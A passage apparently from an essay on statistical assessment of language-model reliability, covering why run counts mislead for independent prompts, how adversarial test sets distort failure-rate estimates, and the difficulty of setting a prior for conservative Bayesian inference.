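An assessor can't use r to detect these clusters, because separate prompts have no natural order. Suppose 1,000 prompts include two templates of ten versions each, and the model fails only on those 20. If the file lists each template's versions together, with other prompts between the two groups, r is 18. After a random shuffle, the expected value of r is 0.38. The model and its answers are the same in both cases, so the assessor should group failures by template instead. Order does matter within a long conversation or task, because an early mistake stays in the text that the model reads next, but r is useful there only if the assessor counts it within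 each one.

Test prompts also rarely follow the frequencies of real use. Many are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, for the same reason that software testers concentrate on odd inputs. Suppose the model fails on 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests and on none of 1,000 ordinary ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous in use, the dangerous ones contribute only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the overall failure probability. The ordinary ones could still contribute up to 0.3%, because 1,000 tests without a failure can't support a stricter bound. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from ordinary requests, which interest testers least. The frequencies can also change after release, as users find out which requests make the model fail.

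CBI also needs a prior confidence θ, which may be the hardest input to supply. Zhao and colleagues note that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance. For cars, they suggest basing θ on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the vehicle. Language models seldom have an equivalent. If a filter screens a model's answers, it can make two kinds of error, like the driving monitor, so an assessor would need separate counts of harmful answers allowed and harmless answers blocked.
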